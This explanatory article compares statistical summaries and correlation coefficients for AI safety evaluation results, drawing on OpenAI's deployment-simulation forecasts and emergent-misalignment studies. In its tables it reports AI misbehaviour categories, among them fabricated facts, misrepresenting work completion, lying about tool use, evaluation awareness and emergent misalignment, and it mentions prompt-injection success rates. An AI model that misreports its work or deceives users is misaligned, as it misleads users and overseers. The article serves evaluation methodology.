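# Statistical summaries for comparing AI safety evaluation results across model families

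## Why can two averages disagree about which model is safer?

A safety evaluation tests how often an AI model does something its developer or users would not want, such as helping with a crime or inventing a fact. Developers and outside researchers run many of these tests on many models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies and governments rely partly on the results when they decide whether to release a model, although the tests vary a good deal in quality. Several hundred separate results are hard to compare, so people summarize them with an average, a ranking or a correlation. Failure rates in one table often differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and two standard averages of such data can disagree about which model is safer.

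### The table and three things to do with it

The results can be arranged in a table with a row for each model and a column for each category of failure. Each cell holds the number of failures and the number of trials, say 20 in 1,000. Dividing the first by the second gives the failure rate, the share of tested responses or tasks in which the model shows a specified unwanted behaviour. When the inputs are deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, the failure rate is called the attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the fraction of attacks that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a second AI model or a simple text-matching program, and it is often a poor proxy for the criterion the researchers had in mind. The cells therefore contain some error before any averaging.

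*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) provides a real table. It uses a sample of about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four successive GPT-5-series models, in which an AI grader checked replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The four models belong to one model family, meaning that they come from one developer or line of development and share data, methods or parent models. For GPT-5.4, the 20 rates range from 2.2 per 100,000 replies, for remarking in its reasoning that it is in an evaluation, to 322.3 per 100,000, for presenting as true something it marked as untrue in its reasoning.

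The distribution of the 20 values is skewed, meaning that most are small and a few are very large. The arithmetic mean (the sum divided by the number of values) is 72.2 per 100,000, and 15 of the 20 categories fall below it. Four categories, all forms of dishonesty about facts or about work done, account for 72% of the total. The median (the middle value when the values are sorted) is about 25, so the mean is almost three times the median, although both are correct summaries of the same model.

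In a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, summarising one model, as here, means reducing its row to a single number. Ordering several models means comparing rows, and doesn't require the size of the gaps between them. Measuring whether two tests agree across models means comparing columns. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve models on several tests of agents, which are models that can act through software tools. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had the highest attack success rate of the twelve on InjecAgent, which plants malicious instructions in the data a tool returns. But it had the second-lowest failure rate on ODCV-Bench, which checks whether an agent breaks legal or ethical rules under pressure to reach a target. Averaging its results would hide this difference. Agreement between tests can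 also hide poor results, since two tests could order the models identically while every model failed both badly.

Two models' averages may also cover different tests, because real tables have missing results. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of agent-safety tests, assembled up to 46 models and nine instruments, but 152 of the 414 possible cells are empty.

### Two models with a hundred failures each

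An invented example shows the disagreement. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 trials in each of five categories on two models. Model A fails 20 times in every category. Model B fails once in each of the first four categories and 96 times in the fifth. Each model fails 100 of its 5,000 trials.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Categories 1 to 4, each | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| Category 5 | 2.0% | 9.6% |
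| Arithmetic mean | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Median | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| Geometric mean | 2.0% | 0.25% |
| Maximum | 2.0% | 9.6% |
| Categories with the lower rate | 1 | 4 |

The arithmetic mean is the expected failure rate if all five categories come up equally often in use. For both models, that rate is 20 in 1,000.

The median is the failure rate in the middle category, where B fails one-twentieth as often as A. But B's median would still be 0.1% if B failed every trial in category 5. Counting the categories each model wins also ignores the size of the differences. B wins four to one, and would still do so if each of its four leads were only a hundredth of a percentage point.

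The geometric mean of five rates is the fifth root of their product, which is the same as averaging their logarithms and converting back. For B this is the fifth root of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 9.6, or 0.25, so B looks eight times safer than A. (A category with no failures would make the product zero, which needs separate treatment.) The maximum is the rate in the worst category tested, and by that measure B is almost five times worse than A. The maximum depends only on that one rate, so a model that failed 9.6% of the time in all five categories would have the same maximum as B.

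*One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (Nematallah, 2026) addresses the same problem in computer performance, where engineers have argued for decades about how to average benchmark results. It recommends first deciding which quantity one wants to raise or lower, and whether absolute or relative changes in it matter. A given absolute change moves the arithmetic mean by the same amount whichever category it occurs in, and the same is true of a given percentage change and the geometric mean. For B, halving the rate in category 5 prevents 48 failures per 1,000 trials and halving the rate in category 1 prevents only half a failure per 1,000, but either change lowers the geometric mean by 13%. Treating the two changes as equal is hard to defend if the aim is fewer harmful replies. It makes more sense when the categories have no common unit and nobody can say how one failure in the first compares with one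 in the fifth, which is close to the case for which Nematallah recommends the geometric mean.

He also separates two uses of an average that people often confuse: estimating a single underlying value from repeated measurements, and scoring a set of different things to compare it with another set. The median works well for the first. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) has five AI models grade the same medical answer and takes the median of their scores. In one case a juror gave 0.30 for one type of harm while the other four gave 0.50 or more, and the verdict was 0.60. All five were measuring the same thing, so the low score probably reflects a peculiarity of that juror, and it does no harm that the median barely depends on it. B's five categories measure different things, so a median across them is wrong to discard the 9.6%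 as if it were a noisy reading of a true value near 0.1%.

The two averages also disagree in published data. Across the nine categories of disallowed content in the OpenAI table, GPT-5.1 has the lower mean, at 25.9 failures per 100,000 replies against 30.5 for GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 has the lower median, at 13.7 against 19.7. The geometric means are close, at 16.2 for GPT-5.1 and 17.3 for GPT-5.4. Most of the disagreement comes from sexual content, where the rate was 53.0 for GPT-5.1 and 110.2 for GPT-5.4. Without that category, GPT-5.4 would have the lower mean as well, at 20.5 against 22.5. Williams and colleagues measured each model on its own users' conversations, in different months, so part of any gap may come from what people asked.

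All of these averages are correct. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish a descriptive statement, that one observed rate exceeds another, from an evaluative claim, that one system is safer. Every line of the A and B table is a descriptive statement. Concluding that B is safer also requires an argument that the chosen number measures what one means by safety, and papers that report a single average seldom give one.

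### Equal weights are a choice

A and B tie on the arithmetic mean only because it weights all five categories equally. Suppose category 5 has a share *w* of the total weight and the other four split the rest equally. A's weighted mean is 2% whatever *w* is. B's is 0.1 + 9.5*w* per cent, which equals 2% only at *w* = 0.2. A looks safer if category 5 gets more weight than that, and B looks safer if it gets less.

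Weighting categories equally is still a choice, because the result depends on how the evaluator drew them. If the evaluator divides category 5 into two narrower ones and B fails at 9.6% in both, B's mean rises from 2.0% to 3.3% even though the model hasn't changed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer's overall score that gives equal weight to every category, such as safety or instruction-following, and to every test within a category. The developer used the score to compare variants of its model and as a target to improve against. A team that does this has set how much more of one failing it will accept in exchange for less of another, whether or not anyone discussed it.

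The problem is worse when failures differ in severity, because an unweighted mean counts a common, mild failure the same as a rare, grave one. Ten failures in 1,000 are 1% whether they are mild or grave. Li and colleagues contrast an agent that sends an unnecessary notification with one that transfers $10,000 to the wrong account. Of the 40 agent-safety benchmarks they catalogued, only two weight failures by severity.

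*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of medical advice, does use weights: a moderate harm counts 8 times as much as a mild one, and a severe harm 24 times as much. Suppose B's category 5 is severe and its other four are mild. Its weighted mean is then (4 × 0.1 + 24 × 9.6) / 28, or 8.2%, four times A's. If category 5 is mild and the other four are severe, the same hundred failures give a mean of 0.2%, a tenth of A's. The researchers chose the 1:8:24 ratio by searching a grid of possible weights for those that kept the ranking of models stable. That is a reason to think the ranking is robust, but not that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

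An evaluation can also avoid adding severities. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) grades each type of risk in a reply from 0 to 5, where telling a patient to stop taking insulin is a 5 and suggesting a saline rinse is a 1. A 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the paper uses the highest grade as the reply's overall risk. It separately reports the number of risk types present, because the highest grade can be the same whether a reply has one serious problem or several.

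In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) rely mainly or wholly on the share of responses that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. The other 22 base the levels on their developers' own judgement or on labels from a language model, or give no reason.

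The reviewers also object that benchmark developers measure how often a model fails on a fixed set of prompts, then present this frequency as the probability of unsafe behaviour. In safety engineering, a risk estimate needs both the likelihood of a failure in use and the severity of its consequences, and a pass rate on those prompts provides neither.

Yu and colleagues partly correct for this by multiplying each failure rate by how common that kind of request is in real conversations. In their figures, Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, failed to refuse similar shares of requests for sexual content (19.4%) and requests involving violence or extremism (15.2%) on a published benchmark. But in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, sexual content made up 5.9% of queries and violence or extremism 0.8%. Weighting the failure rates by these shares gives about 11.5 and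 1.2 per 1,000 queries, nearly a tenfold difference. Yu and colleagues warn that WildChat is a biased sample and that the numbers are only indicative. Weighting by prevalence alone also makes rare requests nearly vanish from the total, and some of the gravest failures may be among them.

### Outliers: errors and real failures

B's 9.6% is an outlier, a value far from the rest. *Standard Practice for Dealing With Outlying Observations*, from the standards body ASTM, gives two possible explanations for such a value. It may be an extreme but genuine result of the variation in the data, in which case the analyst should keep it and treat it like any other. Or it may come from a gross departure from the prescribed procedure or a mistake in calculating or recording. In a safety evaluation, such an error could be a grader that marks refusals as compliance, or a test harness that sends the model a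 garbled prompt.

The size of an outlier does not show whether it is an error or a real result. In the InjecAgent results of Li and colleagues, eleven models had attack success rates of 0 or 2%, while Llama 4 Maverick had 42%, or 21 cases out of 50. Chance is not a plausible explanation, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 29% to 56%. A broken setup could in principle explain the figure, and reading the 21 transcripts would show whether the model carried out the planted instructions. Li and colleagues keep the figure in their results and note that it is 21 times the next highest. If the transcripts confirm the result, deleting it would cut the average across models from 3.7% to 0.2%. That would suggest the attack hardly works on any model and hide the vulnerable one the test was meant to find.

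An incorrect value can also look ordinary. Williams and colleagues report that they first recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000, when the correct value was 267.7. The wrong value was well within the range of the model's other rates, while the correct one was the largest of all 20. A rule that removes extreme values would therefore have kept the wrong value and might have removed the correct one. The error lowered the mean of the 20 rates from about 60 to about 51 but did not change the median, so an analyst who checked only the median would not have noticed it.

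Whether to remove the value therefore has to depend on what caused it. If the grader or the setup was at fault, the evaluator can fix it and rerun the trials, or mark the cell as missing if a rerun is impossible. A later edition of the ASTM standard allows, but does not require, an analyst to reject a value as a result of an investigation. The trade journal Spectroscopy adds that a careful worker records every deleted value and the reason for deleting it, so that others can restore it if the reason turns out to be bad. If the investigation finds no fault, the value stays. Without category 5, B's mean would be 0.1%, a twentieth of A's, even though B fails almost one time in ten in that category, which the evaluator thought important enough to test.

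## How do Pearson, log-scale and rank correlation differ on the same failure rates?

A single extreme rate can affect a correlation more than it affects an average. An average adds each value once, whereas a correlation multiplies two deviations together, so a category that is extreme on both measures counts roughly as the square of its distance from the rest. Safety researchers mostly use correlations to check whether two tests agree about a set of models, or whether a forecast of failure rates matched what happened. In both cases the result can depend on one model or category, and on whether the analyst correlates the rates, their logarithms or their ranks.

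### The three formulas

The Pearson correlation is a number from −1 to 1 for how closely paired values follow a straight line. For *n* pairs of values *x* and *y*, with means x̄ and ȳ, it is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[ Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² ]

Each pair of values adds one product to the sum in the numerator. The product is positive if both values are above their means or both are below, and negative if they are on opposite sides. Dividing by the denominator cancels the units and keeps the result between −1 and 1.

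The log-scale correlation is the Pearson correlation of the logarithms of the rates. On a log scale, the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 100 to 1,000, so equal ratios count equally.

The Spearman correlation is the same formula again, applied to ranks. The smallest value gets rank 1 and the largest gets rank *n*. Tied values share the average of their ranks, so if the two smallest are equal, each gets 1.5, as de Winter, Gosling and Potter (2016) explain in a tutorial for psychologists, *Comparing the Pearson and Spearman Correlation Coefficients Across Distributions and Sample Sizes*. Without ties the formula simplifies to

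ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where *d* is the difference between a pair's two ranks. Pearson is high when the points lie near a straight line. Spearman is high when one value tends to rise with the other, even along a curve.

An invented example shows how one model can affect a correlation. Suppose an evaluator runs two safety tests of 1,000 trials each on five models. The models fail 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 times on the first test and 1, 5, 4, 3 and 2 times on the second. The evaluator then adds a sixth model, which fails 100 times on each test.

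| | Five models | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Log-scale | 0.43 | 0.93 |
| Spearman | 0.00 | 0.43 |

The five original models show no linear relationship between the two tests, but adding the sixth raises Pearson to 0.999. Pearson sums the products of each model's deviations from the two means, and the sixth model's own product makes up 83% of that sum. The sixth model also accounts for the other 17%, because it raises both means to about 19. The five original models are then below average on both tests, so their products become positive even though their failure rates haven't changed.

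Spearman correlation replaces the model's 100 failures with rank 6, the same rank it would have with 6 failures or 1,000. The coefficient still rises to 0.43, which is reasonable because the same model has the most failures on both tests.

For the first five models, the log-scale correlation is 0.43, while the Pearson and rank correlations are zero. Taking logarithms reduces the influence of very high rates and increases the influence of very low ones. The model that fails once on each test is far below the others in ratio terms, so it raises the log-scale correlation.

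Statisticians describe this sensitivity with an influence function, which gives how much an estimate changes when a tiny amount of data is added at a chosen point. *Robust Estimation of Realized Correlation* (2023), a paper about financial markets, notes that Pearson's influence function has no upper limit, while Spearman's has one. The log-scale correlation is a Pearson correlation of logarithms, so its influence function has no limit either, but a rate has to grow or shrink by large multiples before its logarithm is extreme.

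### OpenAI's forecasts of its own failure rates

The GPT-5.4 rates in the OpenAI table come from Williams and colleagues' test of a method for forecasting how often a new model would misbehave once people were using it. Prompts chosen to provoke failures can't measure that rate, and models can often recognize them as tests.

Their method, deployment simulation, starts from real conversations with the previous model. The researchers pick a user message at random, keep the conversation through that message, which they call the prefix, and have the new model write the next reply. The forecast for each category is the share of these replies that the AI graders mark as failures. After release, the same graders check a sample of the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare that failure rate with the forecast.

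For GPT-5.4, the prefixes came from conversations with GPT-5.2, and the real replies came from about 700,000 conversations over two weeks in March 2026. The team registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered a second set, which it published, on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team also made retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

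Williams and colleagues report a log-scale correlation of 0.91 across 60 pairs of forecast and production rates, one for each of 20 categories in each of three models. They list the rates for GPT-5.4 in an appendix, so readers can calculate the Pearson, log-scale and rank correlations for that model and see how the individual rates affect them.

In the table below, rates are per 100,000 replies. The fourth and fifth columns give each category's share of the sum in the numerator of Pearson's formula, calculated from the rates and from their logarithms, respectively. The last column is the difference between each category's rank among the forecasts and its rank among the production rates.

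| Category | Forecast | Production | Share of sum (rates) | Share of sum (logs) | Rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 10% | 12% | 3 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | 281.2 | 259.1 | 25% | 15% | 0 |
| Conceals uncertainty | 339.0 | 246.8 | 29% | 16% | 2 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 11% | 12% | 1 |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1% | 6% | 0 |
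| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 0% | 1% | 0 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1% | 0% | 0 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 1% | −2% | 11 |
| Claims real-world experiences | 15.4 | 34.5 | 1% | 0% | 1 |
| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 1% | 0% | 4 |
| Confirmation hacking | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1% | 0% | 3 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 2% | 0% | 3 |
| Violence | 11.5 | 13.7 | 2% | 1% | 0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.9 | 12.3 | 2% | 2% | 1 |
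| Non-violent wrongdoing | 12.0 | 11.4 | 2% | 1% | 3 |
| Claims background work | 12.1 | 8.3 | 2% | 1% | 5 |
| Mental health | 3.1 | 5.2 | 2% | 7% | 0 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 2% | 11% | 2 |
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 | 2% | 6% | 3 |
| Evaluation awareness | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2% | 12% | 2 |

On the raw rates, the four most common categories account for 75% of Pearson's sum and the four rarest for about 10%. On the logarithms of the rates, the shares are 54% and 36%. Evaluation awareness, which appeared in about one reply in 45,000, counts as much on the log scale as fabricated facts, which appeared in about one in 300.

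Evaluation awareness, at 2.2 per 100,000, amounts to roughly 15 replies in the whole sample, so the logarithm of its rate is much less certain than that of a common failure. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, warns that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

### A 21-fold miss and a 2.5-fold miss

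Two forecasts in the table stand out. In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser tool as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the production rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. For fabricated facts, the forecast was 127.2 and the production rate was 322.3, about 2.5 times as high. Leaving out each in turn gives nine correlations.

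| | All 20 categories | Without calculator hacking | Without fabricated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Log-scale | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Spearman | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.82 |

With all 20 categories (the first column), the three coefficients are similar, but they fall short of 1 for different reasons. The main reason is fabricated facts for the raw Pearson correlation and calculator hacking for the log-scale and rank correlations.

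The reason is the size of each miss in the units used to calculate the coefficient. The square of Pearson's *r* is the share of the variation in production rates that the best straight line through the data accounts for. That share is 76% here, leaving 24% as scatter around the line. From the forecasts, the line predicts a production rate of about 131 for fabricated facts, which is 191 below the real rate, and about 20 for calculator hacking, which is only 16 below. The scatter is the sum of the squares of these gaps, so fabricated facts counts about 150 times as much as calculator hacking. It makes up 80% of the scatter, while calculator hacking makes up 0.5%.

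Calculator hacking even adds a little to the agreement. The mean forecast is 61 and the mean production rate is 72, so 1.7 and 35.2 are both below average and the product of their deviations is positive. An exactly correct forecast would have raised the raw Pearson correlation by only 0.0003.

On the log scale, a 21-fold miss is far from the line whether the rates are high or low, and calculator hacking accounts for 47% of the scatter, compared with 8% for fabricated facts. The pattern is similar with ranks. Calculator hacking has the second-lowest forecast but the eighth-highest production rate, a difference of 11 places, so it contributes 121 of the total Σd² of 222. Fabricated facts is three places out and contributes 9.

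The raw correlation is still useful when absolute errors matter. The forecast for fabricated facts missed by 195 bad replies per 100,000, and the one for calculator hacking missed by 34. The first miss matters more for estimating how many false statements users will receive, and the second for judging whether the method can be trusted for each kind of failure. Williams and colleagues say that large multiplicative errors are what matter to them in practice. Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, was also the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT traffic across these releases. Because the raw correlation hardly registers the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking, it is a poor guide to whether the method would warn of the next new kind of misalignment.

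Removing calculator hacking to report 0.95 would also be hard to justify. Williams and colleagues attribute the forecasting error mostly to differences between the simulated and real environments, which they expect to reduce. But the comparison is supposed to measure forecasting errors, so this one should count even if it can be explained. An analyst who chose the coefficient and the exclusions after seeing this table could report anything from 0.82 to 0.98.

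### A high correlation doesn't mean accurate forecasts

If every forecast in the table had been ten times lower, all three correlations would be the same. Dividing by ten shrinks the top and bottom of Pearson's formula equally, shifts every logarithm by the same amount, and doesn't change the ranks. But the forecast for misrepresenting work completion would have been 28 per 100,000 instead of 281, against a real rate of 259.

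Each coefficient also ignores other distortions:

- The raw Pearson correlation is unchanged if the forecaster adds the same amount to every forecast, even though adding 100 per 100,000 would make the rare categories absurdly wrong.
- The log-scale correlation is unchanged if the forecaster reports the square root of every forecast, which would turn 339 into 18 and 1.3 into 1.1.
- Spearman is unchanged by anything that keeps the forecasts in the same order.

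The real forecasts also have this kind of bias, but it is much smaller. They were too low in 12 of the 20 categories and too high in seven. The geometric mean is 18.2 per 100,000 for the forecasts and 26.9 for the production rates, so the forecasts were about a third too low overall. None of the three correlations shows this, so a separate measure of error is needed, such as the factor by which the forecast and the real rate differ. OpenAI reports a median of 1.5 for this factor.

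A correlation also can't reveal an error shared by the forecasts and the production rates. The same AI graders labelled the simulated and real replies. If a grader flags too many harmless replies in one category, it will tend to raise both rates for that category, and they will appear to agree just as closely.

I think the most serious problem in interpreting a figure like 0.91 is that some failures are much more common than others in every model in the series, and a forecaster gets a high correlation just by knowing which ones. The simplest forecast is that GPT-5.4 will fail exactly as often as GPT-5.2 did in each category. Williams and colleagues list the GPT-5.2 rates, which give the following comparison.

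| | Deployment simulation | "Nothing will change" |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Log-scale | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Spearman | 0.83 | 0.88 |

The no-change forecast does better on two of the coefficients and about equally well on the third, and it doesn't require running the new model. This agrees with the main preregistered test, in which deployment simulation did not beat the previous model's rates across the 20 categories. The reported 0.91 has the same weakness, because it includes each category three times, once for each model.

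A harder test is to correlate the predicted and actual changes from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. For each category, this means dividing both the forecast and GPT-5.4's actual rate by GPT-5.2's rate, then taking logarithms of the two ratios. The correlation is then only 0.39, or 0.73 without calculator hacking. Even these figures may be somewhat too high, because any error in GPT-5.2's rate moves both ratios in the same direction.

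The simulation contains some information about what will change, but a correlation across categories shows this poorly. The study's test of whether rates would rise or fall is more informative. Among categories whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's existing tests reuse prompts that made earlier models misbehave, and they cover only some of the categories. On the 13 large changes where both methods could be compared, the simulation got the direction right 12 times and the existing tests 7 times.

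### A case where the coefficients agree

The choice of correlation sometimes makes almost no difference. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model further on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. They trained two versions of each of 13 models, one on insecure code and one on secure code. The models ranged from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a common measure of its size). Both versions completed 240 unfinished sentences, and another AI model scored how well aligned the completions were.

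The researchers then correlated each model's size with the difference in misalignment rate between its two versions. The Pearson and Spearman correlations were both −0.76. They subtracted the insecure version's rate from the secure version's, so the negative sign means that larger models became more misaligned. Using average scores instead of rates, they report 0.67 for Pearson and 0.65 for Spearman.

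The sizes are very skewed, so this agreement wasn't guaranteed. It arises because the largest models also tend to show large effects. Their points are extreme but follow the trend in the rest of the data, so converting them to ranks changes the correlation little.

Pearson and Spearman coefficients can be nearly equal and still depend to different degrees on a single model. Schreiber and Goldstein list score differences for each model. Correlating each model's average difference with its parameter count gives 0.79 for Pearson and 0.76 for Spearman, somewhat above the figures they report but again close together. Without DeepSeek-V3.1, which has the most parameters and the largest effect, Pearson falls to 0.62 and Spearman only to 0.70. The researchers caution that the two models with the strongest effects, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o, could be driving the correlation, and that only two of the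 open models showed the effect in both training runs. Agreement between Pearson and Spearman is mildly reassuring about the shape of the relationship, but the sample is still only 13 models.

### Which coefficient is steadier on skewed data?

De Winter and colleagues compared the two coefficients by simulation. They fixed a true correlation, drew 100,000 random samples at each of 25 sample sizes from 5 to 1,000, and recorded how much each coefficient varied from sample to sample. A coefficient that varies less gives a more reliable estimate from a single sample.

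Pearson varies less than Spearman from sample to sample when both variables follow a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve in which extreme values are very rare. The advantage is negligible for weak correlations but grows for stronger ones. Spearman's standard deviation across samples is only 0.7% higher than Pearson's at a true correlation of 0.2, 3 to 4% higher at 0.4, and 18% higher at 0.8. Pearson also varied about 6% less in real data from a battery of aptitude tests, where the scores are symmetric and strongly correlated.

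The result reverses when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are more common than in a bell curve. For skewed variables with a true correlation of 0.4, Pearson's standard deviation was 13.5% higher than Spearman's in samples of 18 and 27% higher in samples of 1,000. With a true correlation of 0.8 and samples of 1,000, it was 39% higher.

De Winter and colleagues' closest match to a table of failure rates is a survey in which 9,077 learner and new drivers rated how often they made each of 34 errors or violations, from 1 ("never") to 6. Most answers were "never", and the average was 1.46. They drew repeated samples of 200 drivers and compared the sample correlations with those for the full survey. Pearson varied 18% more between samples than Spearman, the rank correlation. The sample Spearman was also closer on average to the full survey's Pearson correlation than the sample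 Pearson was, with a typical error of 0.061 against 0.070. So on this survey, even a researcher who wanted the Pearson correlation would have done better to calculate Spearman.

They also tested how much a single bad data point changes each correlation. They started with 200 points drawn from a bell curve, which had a Pearson correlation of 0.231 and a Spearman correlation of 0.222. They then added one point and moved it across a grid reaching five standard deviations from the centre in each direction. Pearson ranged from 0.100 to 0.312, while Spearman stayed between 0.204 and 0.233.

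They recommend Pearson when extreme values are rare and outliers unlikely, and Spearman otherwise. They acknowledge that the two coefficients measure different things, and that Pearson is right for someone with a very large sample who only wants to know how close the relationship is to a straight line. *Myths about linear and monotonic associations* defends Pearson more strongly, arguing that researchers shouldn't rule it out in advance even when the relationship is curved.

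De Winter and colleagues are wary of logarithms and other transformations because choosing the right one requires either knowing beforehand how the data are distributed or looking at the data first, which they consider ethically dubious. This objection is weaker for failure rates, because an evaluator can decide before collecting data that a doubling should count the same for rare and common failures. Williams and colleagues had a similar reason for working with ratios. A more practical difficulty is that a rate of zero has no logarithm.

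The simulations apply only partly to safety tables, because they measure how much a coefficient would vary across new samples from the same population, whereas OpenAI's 20 categories are a list that its staff drew up. Spearman's lower variability is a better reason to use it on a sample of models or prompts than on a fixed list of failures.

Rank correlation is also less resistant to outliers in small tables. One added point in 201 barely changes Spearman, but removing calculator hacking from 20 categories raised it from 0.83 to 0.92. *Applications of robust estimators of covariance in examination of inter-laboratory study data* (2018) reports earlier work in which rank correlations resisted outliers well when these made up 1% of the data, even if placed to do the most damage, but shifted appreciably at 5%, which is one row in a table of 20.

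## What does a ranking of models keep, and what does it throw away?

Rank correlation turns two sets of results into two orders before comparing them. Often the order is what people want. A hospital choosing among five models may only need to know which one fails least, and a ranking shows that. Ranking also doesn't assume a straight-line relationship between tests, and one huge rate can't dominate it. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) gives similar reasons for the Friedman test, a standard rank-based way to compare several algorithms on several datasets, and adds that the scores on different datasets needn't share a unit. This matters for safety tests, since one may report a share of successful attacks and another a harm grade from 0 to 5.

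A ranking doesn't show how often each model fails or how much the models differ. Suppose five models fail 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3% and 0.4% of the time. If the last one failed 20% of the time instead, its failure rate would be fifty times higher, but it would still rank fifth. No rank would change, so any rank correlation between this test and another would stay the same. Someone who sees only the ranking can't tell whether the fifth model is slightly worse than the fourth or unfit to release.

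Ranks also exaggerate small differences. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured how susceptible eight open models are to emergent misalignment, the side effect of narrow training that Schreiber and Goldstein studied. Domingues and colleagues trained each model on 13 datasets known to cause it. Their score is the rise in the failure rate divided by the largest rise possible, so a model that goes from 20% to 60% scores 0.5. The table shows each model's average score.

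| Rank | Model | Susceptibility | Gap from the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | |
| 2 | Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.078 |
| 3 | Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.118 |
| 4 | Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.020 |
| 5 | Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.003 |
| 6 | Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.016 |
| 7 | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.070 |
| 8 | Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.259 |

The two smaller Gemma models are one rank apart, and so are Llama and Ministral, although the second pair's results are many times further apart. Domingues and colleagues treat the two Gemma models as tied because their confidence intervals overlap.

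A ranking also leaves out the score that would make a reader question first place. The top model scored 0.001, which is almost no effect, and Domingues and colleagues suspect that their training method barely affected this model, because the method could adjust the attention mechanism in only 16 of the 64 layers.

### Kendall's tau counts pairs

Kendall's tau compares two rankings one pair of models at a time. It is the share of pairs that the two rankings order alike, minus the share they order oppositely. For *n* models without ties, with *C* pairs in the same order and *D* in opposite orders,

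τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2]

The denominator is the number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1 and exactly reversed ones give −1.

The six invented models of the previous section failed 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 100 times on one test and 1, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 100 times on the other. Of the 15 pairs they form, the two tests rank nine in the same order and six in opposite orders, so tau is (9 − 6)/15, or 0.20, compared with 0.43 for Spearman. Spearman squares the number of places each model moves between the rankings, while tau counts reversed pairs. Tau is usually closer to zero, so a tau of 0.6 generally means closer agreement than a Spearman of 0.6.

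Domingues and colleagues report both coefficients for one of their checks, in which they ranked the eight models again using only the questions that were usable with every training dataset. Between this ranking and the original, Spearman was 0.905 and tau was 0.786. Both values result from the same change: the models ranked fourth to sixth came out in reverse order, which reversed three of the 28 pairs, and the other five models stayed where they were.

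Tau is easy to interpret because, without ties, the share of pairs that change order is (1 − τ)/2. *RankShift* (Afolabi and Lee, 2026) ranked 16 AI systems that turn images of pages into text. Changing only the rule for matching a system's output to the answer key gave a tau of 0.767, which means that 14 of the 120 pairs changed order. Changing the file format of the answer key under the stricter matching rules gave an average tau of about 0.33, so roughly a third of the pairs changed order although every system's output was the same. SafetyRepro, an earlier study that Afolabi and Lee cite, found a similar problem in safety tests, where the choice of configuration alone could reverse which model looked safer on every alignment benchmark tested.

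### When many models score zero

Ties are common in safety results because many models never fail a given test. In Li and colleagues' InjecAgent results, ten of the twelve models had an attack success rate of zero, one had 2% and Llama 4 Maverick had 42%, so 45 of the 66 pairs of models are tied.

Suppose a second test separates all twelve models and agrees with InjecAgent on each of the 21 pairs that InjecAgent does separate. The agreement is as good as it could be, but the coefficient depends on how the analyst handles the ties:

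- Dividing by all 66 pairs gives 21/66, or 0.32. This version is called tau-a.
- Tau-b divides by √(P₁P₂), where P₁ and P₂ are the numbers of pairs that each test separates. Here that is √(21 × 66), and the result is 0.56.
- Leaving out every tied pair gives 21/21, or 1.00. This version is known as Goodman and Kruskal's gamma.

Spearman's correlation is 0.65. A paper that reports "Kendall's tau" for data like these therefore has to name the version, and should also give the number of ties. A value of 1.00 based on 21 of 66 pairs is much weaker evidence than the same value based on all 66.

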